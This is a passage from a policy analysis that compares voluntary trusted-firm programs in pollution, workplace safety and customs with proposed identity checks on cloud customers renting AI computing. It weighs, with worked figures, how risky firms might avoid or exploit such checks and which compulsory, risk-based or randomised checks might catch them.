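| Vidovic and Khanna | 33/50, 2,034 facilities | No link with joining |

Heavy polluters were more likely to join both programs, which is the opposite of what one would fear in customs. The formula suggests they joined because the expected loss from being caught was close to zero. Factories already had to report their releases, so joining revealed little that regulators didn't know, and neither program punished members that fell short. Smugglers hide what they do, so these studies are a better guide to whether careless members reform than to whether criminals apply.

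The Voluntary Protection Programs are closer to CTPAT in form. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces US workplace safety law, reviews a workplace's safety system and visits the site. OSHA exempts approved workplaces from routine planned inspections but can still investigate complaints and serious accidents. To reach the top level, a workplace needs injury rates below its industry's average.

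That entry rule keeps out the dangerous workplaces that OSHA would most like to improve, and it makes the program's success hard to judge. If the industry average is 3 injuries per 100 workers and OSHA admits only sites with 1.5 or fewer, members' injury rates will be at least 50 percent below average on the day they join. Employers also keep their own injury records, so a site that wants the exemption has a reason to record fewer injuries.

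### Does staying out give a firm away?

Supporters of voluntary programs can reply that the agency doesn't need risky firms to join. If everyone else does, the risky ones will stand out. The argument has three premises:

1. Almost every honest firm joins.
2. Joining costs an honest firm so little that it has no good reason to refuse.
3. The authority looks more closely at everyone who stays out.

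A risky firm would then have to choose between vetting and close inspection. How well this works depends on how many honest firms join. Suppose 100 of 10,000 firms are risky and all 100 stay out.

| Share of honest firms that join | Honest firms outside | Risky firms outside | Share of outsiders that are risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,950 | 100 | 2% |
| 90% | 990 | 100 | 9% |
| 99% | 99 | 100 | 50% |

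An agency that treats an outsider as a suspect will be wrong 98 times out of 100 at 50 percent membership, and about ten times out of 11 at 90 percent. If half of the risky firms get into the program, then even at 99 percent membership only a third of outsiders are risky, and the 50 risky firms inside receive lighter treatment.

Only about 3,300 members of CTPAT, the customs program, are importers. CBP found more than 27,000 importers' bonds that were too small in fiscal 2025 alone, so most importers must be outside the program. Some firms can't join. GAO's list of eligible businesses describes foreign manufacturers as companies in Canada or Mexico, so the furniture importer's Vietnamese supplier is ineligible however good its security is. A new importer with no history of moving cargo can't join either.

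The cost premise fails for small importers. At $30,000 a year, an honest importer with 200 shipments would lose money by joining, so CBP would learn nothing about its honesty from its absence. The premise is more plausible for truckers on the Canadian and Mexican borders, who may lose car makers' business if they refuse to join. Honest truckers there have a strong reason to join, so one that stays out is a little more suspicious.

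Customs does best at scrutinizing nonmembers more closely. Every legal import has to pass through CBP, so it knows which importers are not members, and it can inspect them more often by moving inspections away from members. If CBP picks shipments at random and always finds the drugs when it opens one, a smuggler who sends ten loads has an 18 percent chance of being caught at least once at the 2 percent inspection rate for members in the earlier examples. The chance rises to 57 percent at an 8 percent inspection rate and 84 percent at a 17 percent rate. Repeated smuggling outside the program therefore becomes risky well before every firm has joined.

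Members' 2 percent inspection rate also gives smugglers a reason to use a member's shipments. Smugglers can get that rate without applying to the program by bribing a member's driver or hiding drugs in a member's container at a foreign warehouse.

Some evidence suggests that firms outside a program respond to critics' attention. After Responsible Care began, the chemical industry cut pollution faster, mainly because non-members sped up their cuts. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have led activists and other critics to concentrate on non-members. They didn't test that explanation, and the industry also changed in other ways during those years.

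An agency may also decide not to use this pressure. For 33/50, the EPA stated that a company that declined to join would get "no special scrutiny". Firms could therefore trust that the program was voluntary, but the EPA gave up the chance to learn from a refusal.

A cloud provider sees only its own customers. If a front company looks at the verification form and goes to a competitor, the first provider loses a sale and learns nothing. Every importer must deal with the same border agency, but no single organization deals with every cloud customer.

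The number of risky customers who would leave depends on how much worse the alternative is. Verification costs the start-up $6,000. Suppose a risky customer renting the same 512 chips also faces a 10 percent chance that the check exposes it, which would cost it $500,000. Its expected cost of verification is then $56,000. If a laxer provider charges 3 percent more on a bill of $1.1 million, moving costs $33,000, so the customer moves. If the laxer provider charges 10 percent more, moving costs about $110,000, and the customer is better off risking the check.

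The laxer provider may be in another country. Heim and colleagues warn that if one country tightens oversight alone, it will push malicious customers and high-risk projects to places with less scrutiny, and governments that doubt the risks of AI may welcome the business. The November 2026 remote-access rule makes it harder for data centers that want more US chips to accept these customers, because chip suppliers now need records of the data centers' customer checks.

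A customer can also avoid reporting by splitting a large job among several providers. Heim and colleagues argue that this is difficult for the most advanced models. Each new generation has tended to need about ten times as much computing as the one before, so a developer would need more than ten providers to keep the next model below the threshold at each one, if the threshold is slightly above today's largest models. Few providers are large enough to take a share of that size. The argument is weaker for smaller jobs, since someone who needs 1.5 times the threshold can split the work between two providers, and someone well below it has no reason to split at all.

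A risky firm's easiest route to chips may be through an intermediary. A verified start-up renting 512 chips at $3 an hour each could quietly sublet 200 of them at $4 and make a profit of $144,000 in 30 days. Its verified status would be worth much more to it than a faster quota decision. The provider would see a customer with honest owners and a plausible purpose. Heim and colleagues add that AI can already help people produce convincing fake identity documents and might do the same for company papers, so the risky firm may not need a real start-up as its front.

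The other premises are more plausible for the largest customers. If 20 companies rent enough computing to train a leading model and 18 complete verification, someone can call the other two. A $6,000 verification is a trivial expense for companies of that size, though even an honest one may refuse on privacy grounds. But providers could not treat a missing verification as a warning sign among the thousands of customers who rent a few hundred chips.

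### A compulsory minimum

If firms can avoid scrutiny by staying out of a voluntary program, the obvious remedy is a compulsory minimum, a basic check that every firm must pass, with the voluntary program and its rewards on top. A risky firm then has to lie, hide behind someone else or leave the market, and a false statement on a form can be easier to prove than smuggling.

The difficulty is the cost to everyone else. The table below uses the earlier example of 10,000 firms, 100 of them risky. Its assumptions are that a basic check costs $2,000 and catches 4 percent of the risky firms it covers, that 90 percent of honest firms and no risky ones have joined the voluntary program, and that the 500 highest-risk firms include 60 of the 100 risky ones.

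| Who gets the basic check | Checks | Total cost | Risky firms caught, on average | Cost for each one caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | $20 million | 4 | $5 million |
| The 500 highest-risk firms | 500 | $1 million | 2.4 | About $420,000 |
| Non-members only | 1,090 | $2.2 million | 4 | About $545,000 |

Checking every firm costs nine times as much as checking only non-members and catches no more firms. The advantage of checking only non-members disappears if risky firms have joined the program. If 20 had joined, those checks would miss all 20.

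The US Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have made cloud providers verify all their foreign customers. Heim and colleagues report that critics called it ineffective against cyberattacks and said it would harm privacy and US providers' ability to compete. Heim and colleagues would check only the very largest customers but include American ones, since dangerous models can be developed in the US too.

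Minimum checks required in only one country don't bind laxer providers abroad. Heim and colleagues point to the Financial Action Task Force, the international body that sets standards against money laundering, as a model for getting many governments to apply the same checks. They also discuss a "club" in which countries could buy advanced chips only if they enforced the agreed oversight. This would give governments a reason to join, as trusted programs do for firms. But the club could damage the US chip industry, and it would lose its leverage once countries could buy equally good chips elsewhere.

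Some firms would escape a check on cloud customers. A company that trains models in its own data center has no cloud provider to check it, and a provider that owns part of an AI developer has a reason not to look closely at that developer. Heim and colleagues suggest direct inspections and whistleblower protection for these cases.

A compulsory minimum also produces information on firms outside the voluntary program. To find out whether their members are safer than nonmembers, CBP and the cloud providers would need something like the factories' compulsory reports.

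### Vetting by size or risk

Checking the largest firms first works well if they cause most of the harm. The EPA began 33/50 by inviting the 509 companies with the largest releases. Together they produced more than three-quarters of the total, so the EPA could have reached most of the pollution without inviting thousands of smaller companies.

Customs can't rely on size in the same way. One container can hold enough drugs to supply a city, and most of the incidents CBP records involve parcels. For CBP, a new company that imports an unlikely product from an unlikely place is a better target than a retailer with 100,000 containers, and CBP already uses its scoring system to look for this kind of pattern.

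Cloud computing falls in between. Training the most capable models takes a great deal of computing, so a check based on how much a customer uses would cover most of the companies able to do it, but it would miss a criminal who needs only eight chips to run a stolen model. Heim and colleagues suggest also considering other signs of risk, such as training on biological sequence data, and looking below the threshold for customers who might be splitting their work to stay under it. At present, providers would have to take the customer's word for some of this.

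Any fixed threshold also gives firms a reason to stay just under it. If checks start at 500 chips, a provider should expect more customers to rent 499. It could discourage this by adding up the chips rented by accounts that share an owner or a payment method, and by checking a small random sample of customers below the threshold.

### Using the saved effort on non-members

A trusted program frees inspectors and staff to look elsewhere, which may be the main way it helps catch firms that never join. How much this helps depends on how well they choose what to inspect. If one non-member shipment in 500 contains contraband, 1,000 extra random inspections will find about two cases. If CBP's scoring can pick out a group where one shipment in 50 contains contraband, the same number of inspections will find about 20.

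CBP shouldn't spend all of the saved effort on outsiders. If members know that nobody will check them again, the risky firm in the earlier table gains most by joining and changing nothing. CBP could keep 100 of the 1,000 inspections for members chosen at random. It would give up about two of the 20 expected finds among outsiders, but every member would face some risk of a surprise inspection.

King and Lenox compare Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Both the institute and the government regulator could inspect plants, and the regulator could close them. The institute has twice given the regulator its assessments of a member, and in one case the regulator shut a plant down. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King lists outside pressure and impartial checks among the features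 that effective programs share. Conditions for self-regulation were favorable in the nuclear industry, because it had few companies and they competed less than chemical firms do.

A cloud provider could free staff in the same way. If it normally spends two hours a year reviewing each of 400 large customers, and verification removes that work, it gains 800 hours. That is enough time for 100 full-day investigations of unverified accounts, starting with new companies that ask for many chips at once or share a payment card with an account the provider has closed. It would still need to keep some of those hours for verified customers, since a start-up that sublets its chips will look legitimate in its documents.

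A customer that fails one provider's investigation can apply to another the same day. A shared list of refused customers would prevent this, but one provider's mistake could then shut an honest start-up out of every cloud. The list would need an appeals process run by someone other than the provider that made the mistake.
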